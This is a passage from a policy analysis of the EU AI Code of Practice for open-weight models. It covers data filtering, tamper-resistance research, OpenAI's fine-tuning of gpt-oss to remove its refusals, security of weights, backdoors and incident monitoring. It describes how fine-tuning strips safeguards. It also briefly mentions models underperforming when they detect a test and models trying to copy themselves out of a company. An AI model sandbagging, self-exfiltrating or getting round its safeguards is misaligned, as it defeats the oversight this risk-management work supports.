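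In the harder format, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance. They did no worse on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them further for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. In one case, a different kind of attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but failed in the harder format.

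An attack of this size took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more. They expect good training material to be scarcer than computing power, because the documents and questions they used, which other researchers had compiled, cost more than $200,000 to make. Genuinely dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. But the team did not study how the effort of collecting such material relates to the success of an attack, and $200,000 would not stop a government or a wealthy group.

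The filter, the attack and the test also came from the same benchmark. The team drew the filter's key terms from the documents it later used in the attack, and the test questions covered the same topics. The result therefore shows that filtering works on a subject the developer has described well in advance, but it is weaker evidence about subjects the developer did not think of.

### When the dangerous text is in the prompt

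Filtering training data affects only what a model has learned, and a user can supply the missing information with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented this. But no combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

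O'Brien and colleagues play down this weakness by arguing that anyone who can search for the text can also read it without the model's help. That is convincing for a single fact in a single paper, but less so for a capable model that searches the web, compares dozens of papers and explains why an experiment failed, which a novice could not easily do alone. The team's 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to test the difference. The team had not trained them to follow instructions, and they were less capable than other open-weight models of their size.

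### Which dangers filtering can reduce

Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise scientific knowledge than for toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, and a model trained without them cannot easily reconstruct it. Toxicity and compliance require no special knowledge, so removing examples does not remove the tendency. This hypothesis fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it at the scale of the most capable models.

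Casper and colleagues reach a similar view in their later review. Filtering out whole fields of science or engineering appears to make models more durably safe, while filtering for simple tendencies or narrow scientific topics does not. They leave open whether filtering can work where harmful and useful abilities are closely linked, as in attacking and defending computer systems.

Filtering therefore offers signatories a rather narrow benefit. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, and filtering has good experimental support for only part of one, the biological part of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Large-scale cyberattacks fall into the area that Casper and colleagues leave open. Harmful manipulation and loss of control probably depend more on general abilities and tendencies than on rare facts. Measure 5.1's example of data filtering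 is the removal of data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, the use with the weakest evidence.

Filtering also has to happen early. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter missed too much, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. Casper and colleagues add that filters have to handle many languages and often remove harmless documents too. A provider that first considers publishing its weights when the model is finished has missed its chance to use filtering, the one safeguard on the Code's list that is likely to last.

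### The filter that made no difference

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the company reused filters built for GPT-4o and cut several biology-related data sets by about half. To test the effect, they compared gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that performed about as well on general tests but whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the scores. If the filtering had worked, gpt-oss-120b should have been worse at biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

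This result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because OpenAI filtered its data much less heavily. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that their filter flagged, whereas OpenAI kept about half of the data sets in question. Scientific texts often repeat each other, so half of them may teach a model nearly as much as all of them. The comparison was also less controlled, since gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in relevant ways besides the cut in biology data. Finally, Wallace and colleagues tested practical skills such as finding the error in a laboratory procedure, for which a strong reasoning model may depend less on memorised facts.

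Still, gpt-oss is much closer to the models that Article 55 covers than the small models in *Deep Ignorance*. Its result shows that a developer can truthfully say it filtered the training data even when the filtering hardly changed the model's abilities. Casper and colleagues find such claims hard to compare because developers often don't report how much data they removed. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several leading developers that had mentioned filtering and found that none gave precise details of what it had removed or how it had checked the effect. An AI Office assessor would need both, and would want the model's scores with and without the filter.

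### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a model after pretraining. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge or abilities. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to bring out the unwanted behaviour and adjusts the weights so that such attempts achieve less. If either method worked reliably, a provider could apply it to a finished model shortly before publication, which would be far more convenient than filtering.

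In 2024 several research groups reported progress on safeguards that survive fine-tuning of published weights. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed this durability for the best-known method, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by Qi and colleagues (2024) and an evaluation by Che and colleagues (2025) soon contradicted them. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both evaluations found that the protected models struggled to resist fine-tuning attacks. The models also wrote less fluently and lost abilities unrelated to the dangerous subject. Across the field, the methods of that period failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

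One reason for these failures is that post-training changes a model only superficially. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little more training on a related task brings them back. Testing methods were another problem, because a developer who reports that a safeguard survived one attack has not shown that it would survive a better one. O'Brien and colleagues apply the same caution to their own results, noting that such tests give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave.

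*Deep Ignorance* directly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues had rated the most tamper-resistant method of its kind. As long as nobody altered the weights, circuit breaking was about as good as filtering, and better on some of the multiple-choice tests. It failed much sooner than filtering when the team trained the models further, and it failed quickly even when they used ordinary text unrelated to biology. Tse and colleagues describe this as a risk of accidents, since a company that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken the safeguards without meaning to or noticing. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change after training on ordinary text.

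The team also tried teaching models false information about dangerous biology, hoping this would hinder attackers. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked better, making the models more resistant to several attacks than either method did alone.

In 2026, Casper and colleagues still list tamper-resistant training and unlearning among the open technical problems. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical methods can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Robustness under Measure 5.1 then depends on how much money, skill and material an attacker needs, and whether the people the signatory worries about have them.

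### Whom the testers have to match

Appendix 3.2 of the Code approaches that question through model testing. Evaluators must use state-of-the-art techniques, including fine-tuning, additional tools and more computing time, to draw out everything the model can do. They must also reduce the chance that the model performs below its ability because it detects a test. They must be at least as skilled as the people who misuse the model in the signatory's risk scenarios. Finally, they must reproduce the conditions in which people are expected to use the model, based on planned products and known uses of similar models.

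People will connect published weights to whatever tools they like, so the signatory has to look at how people already use similar open-weight models. Where it cannot rule out the same use of its own model, it has to test for that use.

The Code does not describe a typical misuser, but it is more specific about thieves. For the security commitment, the glossary describes an outside attack by a non-state group as the work of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A signatory could use a similar profile for misuse, but it would have to justify the choice. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats such profiling as work to do before an open release, because the release is irreversible and makes every earlier step more important.

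When testing safeguards, the attacker skill that matters is that of the most capable person willing to share a modified model, even if the scenario concerns an amateur. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models require a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced people. But they also note that a single successful modification can spread. Someone with money and skill can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, and people who couldn't have done the work themselves can then download it.

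Appendix 3.3 requires the signatory to test its safeguards, including under fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking, with a breadth and depth that match how much its justification depends on them. The signatory must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The last point is a particular problem for published weights, because their safeguards stay the same while attackers' methods improve.

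Under the two appendices, an open-weight provider can claim that its safeguards will hold, but must then test them thoroughly against capable attackers. Or it can assume that they will fail, remove them itself, and show that the resulting model is not dangerous enough to matter. The evidence on tampering makes it very hard to support a claim that refusals will hold, and OpenAI took the second approach with gpt-oss.

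### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had previously reported mostly how often the published version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues argued that this measures the wrong model, since a determined attacker will modify the published one. They tried to produce the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could, in biology and in hacking, and to compare its abilities with those of existing models. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model to be far from a worrying level.

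OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised training material and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do a great deal of further training. The researchers ran the attack with OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few outsiders could match. They made one version of the model that no longer refused requests and others with additional training in biology or hacking.

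After further training, the model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. On a biology test that asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the published version scored zero because it refused to answer. After the further training, the model scored above the human expert benchmark of about 20%. Anyone who had tested only the published version would have concluded that it was harmless on this subject.

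The altered model did less well on the remaining biology tests. It still fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model, by one point on one of the four main tests and did worse on the others. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI. On these, the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with web access.

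The additional training hardly improved the model's hacking. Its scores on professional-level competition puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The team attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which specialised training did not fix. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder in a live network.

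OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level of its internal safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful additional help to create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level either. The card also reports that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b on most biology tests. These two findings contributed to the decision to publish.

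The study has weaknesses, several of which Wallace and colleagues list themselves. Their training material was small and incomplete, their tools were simple, and they did not try giving the model back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A patient attacker might therefore do better. The team also did not subject other open-weight models to the same treatment, so it underestimated how dangerous those models could become, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But on one test of laboratory troubleshooting, gpt-oss was significantly better than its open-weight rivals even before the team altered it, so the release did add some capability.

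Copying this design would not be enough for a signatory to meet the Code. The study covers biology and hacking, but the Code also requires an assessment of harmful manipulation and loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. The Code has no such exception, so a signatory that agreed with them would still have to assess the risk. OpenAI's staff did most of the work on their own company's model, whereas the Code generally requires independent evaluators as well.

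The study's main conclusion also depends on the model being fairly weak. Wallace and colleagues could safely assume that all safeguards would fail because the model without them was still below OpenAI's threshold. They warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach the "High" level, and that safe releases will then probably need new methods. They mention ways to stop people from tuning a model for certain tasks, but these methods performed poorly in the evaluations.

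### How much testing is proportionate

A worst-case test requires specialists in each field, weeks of work and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing. Requiring it for every release would burden some providers for little benefit, especially if a model is obviously far from dangerous. The Code's principle of proportionality allows lighter testing in such cases.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) assesses each possible evaluation by its burden and its effectiveness. An evaluation is suitable if it reaches a minimum level of effectiveness, and necessary if no less burdensome evaluation would be equally effective. From those that meet both conditions, the assessor chooses one whose effectiveness is appropriate for its burden. In practice, this means starting with less burdensome tests and moving to more demanding ones when the results are inconclusive,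 when the model scores too high for the test to measure its ability, or when the risk looks greater than expected. The paper emphasizes continuing until the assessor has adequate confidence, so that proportionality does not override precaution. It acknowledges that there is no settled method for weighing the information an evaluation provides against its burden.

For open weights, a sensible first test would use a version of the model without refusals, since the published version can score zero because it refuses rather than because it lacks the capability. If the refusal-free version scores well below the signatory's risk tiers on cheap biology and hacking tests, the signatory could reasonably stop there. If it scores close to a tier, the signatory would need to train it further, as OpenAI did, and should assume a better-funded attacker the closer the score is to that tier.

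The same method leads to more testing for published weights than for a hosted model with the same abilities, because a further test is worth more when the provider cannot correct a mistake after release. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers of open-weight models set more conservative triggers for starting evaluation than developers of closed models.

A company that can pay for training above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can probably also afford thorough tests, and a provider's small size does not protect the people exposed to the risk. Small firms might still object that requiring such tests favours rich companies. The Code lets small and medium-sized enterprises ask the AI Office for support with external evaluation.

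### What a provider can claim on release day

Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must describe each safeguard, explain how it meets Measure 5.1 and state its limitations. It must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when its capabilities are fully elicited. For a hosted model, the first assessment roughly describes what the public can do. For an open-weight model, it describes what people can do if they leave the model unmodified, and the second describes what a capable attacker can do.

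A provider can truthfully claim that the published version refuses a certain share of harmful requests, if it adds that others can remove the refusals. It can claim that it filtered its training data, if it reports how much it removed and how the filtered model scored before and after further training. It can recommend a filter to businesses that build on the model, but it cannot count that filter as protection against people who choose not to use it.

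The most important claim concerns what the model can do without its safeguards. A truthful version might read: "With a budget of about two million dollars and the best methods available to us in August, our testers could not raise the model above the following scores in biology and hacking, which are below our limit." This specifies the attacker, the date and the result, and anyone can check whether the limit is reasonable. It does not rule out better results by others, so the safety margin between the scores and the limit has to allow for them.

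A provider cannot truthfully claim that its safeguards will prevent misuse of the published model, or that testers' failure to make the model help with an attack shows it cannot. If the model exceeds the limit without its safeguards, no method in these studies would reliably bring it back under the limit once the weights are public. The provider would then have to rely on the one example in Measure 5.1 that does not depend on what others do with the weights, which is to withhold them for now.

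## What is left to secure once weights are public?

A provider that withholds its weights, even for a few weeks, has to stop other people from publishing them first. Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect their models and the physical infrastructure behind them well enough to keep the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable. In the text by Samwald and colleagues, the commitment lasts only until a model's parameters are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted", and it does not apply to a model less capable than one the public can already download.

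### Why a planned release still needs guarding

An open-weight provider has reason to protect its weights before release, even though it plans to give them away, because it does not know whether it may release them until it has finished its assessment. If somebody steals the weights a month before the planned date and uploads them, the model becomes public before the outside evaluators have finished and before the AI Office has seen a Model Report. If the tests then show that the risks are unacceptable, the provider can no longer hold the model back. The stolen files could also be a test version that never had any safeguards.

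Evaluation increases the security risk because it gives more people access. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should, where appropriate, have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory must consider the security implications, and outside evaluators must have their own information security procedures.

It is debatable whether the Act itself applies this early. The legal commentator Zhang Ying points out in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. She concludes that the duties may not apply to a model that exists only inside a laboratory. However, a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and the Commission counts the main training run as part of the model's lifecycle. A signatory has less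 room to argue this, since Commitment 6 plainly covers unreleased models.

### What signatories must do

Each signatory first sets a Security Goal naming the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover criminal groups and other outsiders without state backing, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects. Insiders include employees, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, so each signatory must decide whether it expects them.

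Appendix 4 then lists objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it:

| Part of Appendix 4 | Main objectives | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders out of the company's networks | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Unreleased weights | Know where every copy is and prevent unauthorised copying or access | A register of devices and locations, alerts when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption |
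| Interfaces to unreleased weights | Limit which people and programs can reach the weights | Checks of access rights at least every six months, code review, caps on how fast data can leave |
| Insider threats | Prevent theft and sabotage by staff or by models | Background checks, isolated environments for running models, checks of training data for tampering |
| Assurance | Confirm that the other measures work | Independent reviews, simulated attacks, a team that responds to alerts |

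Because weights are very large files, the cap on outgoing data forces a thief to move them slowly, which makes the thief easier to catch. A signatory may replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective if it justifies the change in its Model Report. It may also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable during development.

### What publication leaves to protect

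Commitment 6 covers a model until "its parameters" become public. Providers usually have several versions of a model, and the better reading treats each set of parameters separately, so that publishing one version does not end the protection of the others. Appendix 4 refers to "unreleased model parameters", and the Code's recitals call for interpretation in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. Ending protection for every version when one is published would work against that aim.

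How much security an unreleased version needs depends on what a thief would gain from it. A version that merely lacks refusals adds little once the ordinary version is public, because others can remove the refusals themselves, but one that the provider has trained further in biology or hacking for a worst-case test is much more valuable. For example, anyone who stole the versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI made for its own test would have benefited from the company's best training methods.

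Later models need the full protection of Appendix 4 from early in their development, particularly if they will be more capable than the published version. Many of the general measures, such as network security and staff checks, protect the whole company, so they must continue as long as it has any unreleased model covered by the commitment.

Some training and test data also deserves protection. A developer that filters dangerous documents out of its training data may keep the documents an attacker would need to teach the model the missing knowledge. Recital 115, as the European Commission reproduces it, lists data among the things to protect, but Commitment 6 does not.

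Finally, the provider has an account on the platform where people download the model. Anyone who takes over that account could delete the files, replace them with altered ones or publish something else under the provider's name. Samwald and colleagues do not mention such accounts.

### When somebody else's open model is better

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with publicly downloadable parameters. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free to download.

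The signatory initially decides whether its model qualifies, without needing the AI Office's agreement. The Code does not expressly require it to justify the exemption in its Model Report, though it does require this for a claim that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than another. The signatory must still keep track of its key decisions on risk and show them to the AI Office on request. A report without a Security Goal would probably prompt a request.

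The sentence does not specify which capabilities count. Suppose an unreleased model scores 60 points on a hacking test and 40 on a biology test, while a public model scores 50 and 80. The public model has the higher average, but a thief who wants to break into computers would prefer the unreleased one. The exemption achieves its purpose only if the public model is better at everything that matters for systemic risk. On this reading, a signatory cannot cite one public model that is better at hacking and another that is better at biology, because the text requires a single model that surpasses the signatory's. A model that only equals a public one does not qualify either.

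Careless testing can also make a signatory's model look weaker than it is, so that it seems to qualify for the exemption. Appendix 3 sets demanding standards for testing in the full risk assessment, but it is unclear from the exemption whether they apply to this comparison. Since a model wrongly judged exempt would be excused from every security measure in the Code, a signatory should at least use results that meet those standards.

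The exemption lets one company's release lower another's duty. If company A guards a hosted model's weights as Appendix 4 requires, and company B then publishes a more capable model, the Code lets A drop those measures, although A's model and its attackers have not changed. This holds even if B has not signed the Code or completed an assessment. As worded, the exemption would also apply if B's model were stolen and posted for anyone to download, because its parameters would then be publicly available. By the same logic, Commitment 6 would stop applying to the stolen version of a provider's own model once it was publicly uploaded, although the provider would still have to report the theft.

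Supporters of the exemption can reply that money spent on guarding an inferior model would do more good elsewhere. This is convincing about theft, but Commitment 6 also covers unauthorised access. An intruder on A's servers could alter a model that millions use, and B's release does not prevent that. Someone who stole A's weights could also study them for ways to defeat the safeguards on A's hosted service. An exemption limited to the theft of weights would have met the argument about cost while keeping protection against sabotage.

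A company that earns its money from a hosted model has commercial reasons to keep the weights secret and will probably go on guarding them. A company that plans to publish a second-best model has less reason to guard its weights. The exemption matters most for this kind of company, because its development systems may be poorly protected when it starts training a model that is no longer second best.

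### The Act has no end point

The Act's own cybersecurity duty, in Article 55(1)(d), has no exemption for inferior models and does not end when the weights are published. The words "if appropriate" in Recital 115 leave room for less protection at some stages, but the recital sets no end point either.

The duty to provide "adequate" protection does not oblige an open-weight provider to keep public files secret. A download the provider has invited is not one of the leaks, unauthorised releases or thefts the recital lists. When the provider intends the weights to be copied, "adequate" can reasonably mean no protection against copying. The recital also lists the circumvention of safety measures, which is harder to reconcile with open release. Read literally, this includes people who remove the refusals from their own copies, and no provider can secure a model against that. It makes more sense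 to deal with such tampering under the duty to mitigate risk.

The difference between the Code and the Act matters most for the official copy on the download page and for inferior models that are still unpublished. Where the Code requires no security measures, following it is little evidence of complying with the Act. A signatory with an exempt model should therefore be ready to explain its security measures directly under Article 55. It could fairly argue that a weak model needs some protection, but only a modest amount.

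### Altered files and hidden backdoors

Security also means making sure that nobody has changed a file. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A coding model might, for example, write safe programs until a certain phrase occurs in the request and then insert a flaw. Ordinary testing can easily miss this, because the testers do not know the phrase. The legal position depends on where the alteration takes place:

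| What happens | Commitment 6 of the Code | Article 55(1)(d) of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| An insider or intruder plants a backdoor before release | Covered, unless the model is exempt | Covered |
| An attacker takes over the provider's account and replaces the published files | Doubtful, because the commitment has ended for that version | Probably covered |
| Somebody uploads an altered copy from a different account | Not covered | Probably not covered |

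For the first case, Appendix 4.4 requires measures against sabotage and gives training data checks as the standard method. Measure 3.1 also mentions reviewing that data for signs of poisoning, the deliberate insertion of harmful examples. These checks matter more for open weights than for a hosted model, because a provider that discovers a backdoor after publication cannot remove it from other people's copies.

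In the second case, the Act offers a firmer basis than Commitment 6, because Recital 115 includes defence against cyberattacks and replacing the official files is a cyberattack on the model as the provider supplies it. It could be argued that Commitment 6 still applies because the attacker's files are a new, unauthorised release. But that commitment is about keeping the provider's weights from getting out, and the attacker may have used only weights that were already public. The harm could be large, since a replacement that went unnoticed for one day would reach about 100,000 downloads for a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b.

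The provider can easily reduce the risk of tampering. It can require several people to approve any change to the files and publish a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. It should publish the checksum somewhere other than the download page, so that an intruder cannot replace both at once. A matching checksum shows only that a copy is the same as the file the provider released, so it cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in that file.

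The third case concerns files outside the provider's control. An altered copy under a similar name can deceive people, but the provider's own systems and files remain intact. The provider can publish checksums and ask the platform to remove such copies. Any legal duty to act would more plausibly come from the provider's obligations to mitigate and monitor risk than from its cybersecurity obligations.

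### The Commission's first questions about security

The Commission made security one of the first subjects of its enforcement. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August 2026) reports an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, above all how they prevent "humans or AI" from stealing the model. Since the article appeared on 26 August, the first requests must have gone out before 29 August, as Mätzler reports but Mondaq does not.

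Accounts differ on how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes Article 91 requests to model providers as legally binding, with fines for companies that ignore them. Euractiv also reports that companies must answer, but adds that the Commission would send a second request before a silent company risked a fine.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. In October, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions on security, and that about twenty others had received questions on copyright and training data. She had told Euractiv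 that the Commission was already in close contact with some providers and so did not write to all of them.

She has since named two recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, and confirmed that Chinese companies also received requests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa, links the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to test runs in which their models attacked other companies. Neither that report nor TVN24's makes clear whether the Chinese companies were in the security group.

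The public therefore does not know whether the Commission has asked any company about the security of an open-weight model. Chinese developers publish their weights more often than American ones, so it is plausible that one of them was in the group of ten. OpenAI has published weights too, but no public information suggests that the questions it received concerned gpt-oss. Meta and Mistral, which have also released open-weight models, did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

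The Commission can learn a good deal about published models without asking their developers. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes how the Commission's Joint Research Centre runs Chinese open-weight models on its own protected computers, without negotiating special access or licences with the developers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing several Chinese models. These tests can measure what a published model does, but they cannot show how its developer guards the next one, so the Commission still depends on the developer's answers for that.

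## How can a provider detect and report incidents in a model it does not host?

After release, a provider has to find out whether its model is contributing to harm and report any serious incident. A provider that hosts its model can start with its own usage records. An open-weight provider has no such records for copies on other people's computers, so it has to rely on public sources and reports from others.

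Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor a model after placing it on the market, and Commitment 9 requires them to track, document and report serious incidents. According to the recitals, this work has to begin before an incident occurs because evidence is often scattered, and some may be lost or overwritten by the time the provider hears of the incident.

### Eleven ways to monitor a model

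Monitoring under Measure 3.5 is mainly meant to show whether the model's risks may have become unacceptable and whether the signatory needs to update its Model Report. Samwald and colleagues give eleven example methods. Signatories must take them into account but need not use them all, as long as their monitoring as a whole is appropriate.

| Method | On copies the provider does not host | Main limit |
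|---|---|---|
| 1. Collecting feedback from end users | Possible | The provider does not know who the users are |
| 2. Offering anonymous reporting channels | Possible | People have to know about the channel |
| 3. Offering incident reporting forms | Possible | Victims may not know which model was involved |
| 4. Paying rewards for finding faults | Possible | Existing copies keep the fault |
| 5. Setting up community evaluations and leaderboards | Easier than for a hosted model | They measure what a model can do, not what people do with it |
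| 6. Talking regularly with affected groups | Possible | These groups notice effects but may not be able to link them to a model |
| 7. Searching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Possible | The search finds only what somebody has made public |
| 8. Supporting independent research | Easier than for a hosted model | Researchers see the model but not its private use |
| 9. Logging and analysing inputs and outputs | Needs user traffic | Marked outputs that turn up in public are a partial exception |
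| 10. Collecting information on breaches of use restrictions | Possible if there are restrictions | Many licences contain none |
| 11. Monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | Hardly arises | People who run the weights can read the reasoning themselves |

Nine of the eleven methods work without user traffic, so an open-weight provider can put together a monitoring programme that looks respectable on paper. But criminals who successfully use private copies have no reason to report themselves, and the provider cannot replace the ninth method, the only one that can reveal misuse nobody outside the provider has noticed or reported.

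The provider can recover some of this information from services that keep logs. If it runs a chatbot built on the model, Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor the model there too. This monitoring shows how ordinary customers use the model, though people who want to hide their use will tend to avoid the service. Other companies that host the same weights also see their customers' requests, and the Code's recitals encourage signatories to arrange with such companies to share information about risk. A provider could ask the largest hosts for regular figures on the abuse they detect.

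Such agreements face obstacles. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the problems of monitoring deployed AI for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. They held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They found that developers, hosts and companies that build on models each have only part of the information, and that logs may contain personal data that a host cannot legally share without consent. Privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

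Their survey also gives reasons not to rely too heavily on logs. Anthropic's Clio, a tool that analyses conversations with the company's hosted models, cannot definitively determine what a user intended. A hospital's security team and someone planning to attack the hospital could make much the same request for code that scans a network. A host therefore also needs outside reports to learn what happened next, but it can compare those reports with its logs.

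A provider can also learn from incidents involving other companies' models. Under Measure 7.6, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can be a reason to update the Model Report. The glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If criminals use a competitor's similarly capable open-weight model to attack a power company, a provider should ask whether they could have used its own model the same way.

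### Access for outside evaluators

Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The provider can give access through an API, on its premises, on its own hardware, or by making the parameters "publicly available for download", so publishing the weights can fulfil part of a monitoring duty.

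Publishing the weights fulfils only part of the provider's duty to give evaluators access. Evaluators must have access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought (the reasoning that some models write out before they answer) and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The public weights give them the published version and its reasoning, but the provider may have kept a version without refusals for its own tests. If so, it must give evaluators access to that version separately and publish the criteria it uses to assess their applications. Evaluators could remove the refusals from the public weights themselves, but doing this badly could make the model look less capable than it is.

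A free download also does little for a university group that cannot afford the hardware to run a very large model. The measure calls for "adequate" access, so the provider should offer such groups computing time or a hosted version.

Evaluators often have to modify a model in ways its licence forbids. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as following the provider's procedure for responsible disclosure. Under that procedure, the provider can delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase systemic risk. A host can use the delay to repair its service, while an open-weight provider can prepare a better version and warn the businesses it knows of. A longer delay will not help fix copies that are not replaced. However, once an attack method is public,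 people can use it on those copies for as long as they exist. The provider and the evaluator may reasonably disagree about which consideration matters more.

### What public sources reveal

Searches of forums and malware reports only find misuse that somebody has noticed and written about. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring relies heavily on news coverage. Rao and colleagues report from their literature review that each incident database applies its own criteria, that there is no central reporting office, and that users may not report a problem if reporting is burdensome or they don't know they can. Some harm is also too diffuse for any individual to notice. If a model helps spread slightly misleading messages to thousands of people, perhaps none of them will have an incident to report.

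Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for serious incidents by considering the eleven methods again and reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users, downstream modifiers and companies that build on the model to report incidents, by telling them about direct channels to the provider or the authorities. An open-weight provider can easily do this by putting a contact address in the model's documentation, though people who receive the model from somebody else may never see it.

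The tenth method, looking for breaches of use restrictions, works only if the provider has set some. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licences, which let people use a model for almost anything, so most of these models have no use restrictions to breach. Another 17.8% have custom licences that include a use policy, and Google's Gemma models, 3.4% of the total, have a separate use policy.

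*Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model from the Swiss AI project, uses the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but its developers record each person's assent to an acceptable-use policy before a download from their page begins. That record could give the provider a list of people to warn or question after an incident. It does not include people who get the model from somebody else, which the licence allows. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* argues that Apache 2.0 leaves no legal room for limits on downstream use, so it is doubtful that the policy would bind these people.

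Lawyers have long doubted whether providers can enforce such terms. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the restrictions in these licences rest on copyright, and that it is unclear whether copyright protects models. This matters less for monitoring, since a provider can record a breach even if it cannot sue over it. The greater difficulty is that the companies most likely to respect the terms, because they fear legal trouble, are also the least likely to cause an incident. Rao and colleagues also found little tracking of breaches. One workshop participant said that downstream users can further train models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations do not monitor for this.

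### Tracing a derivative to its source

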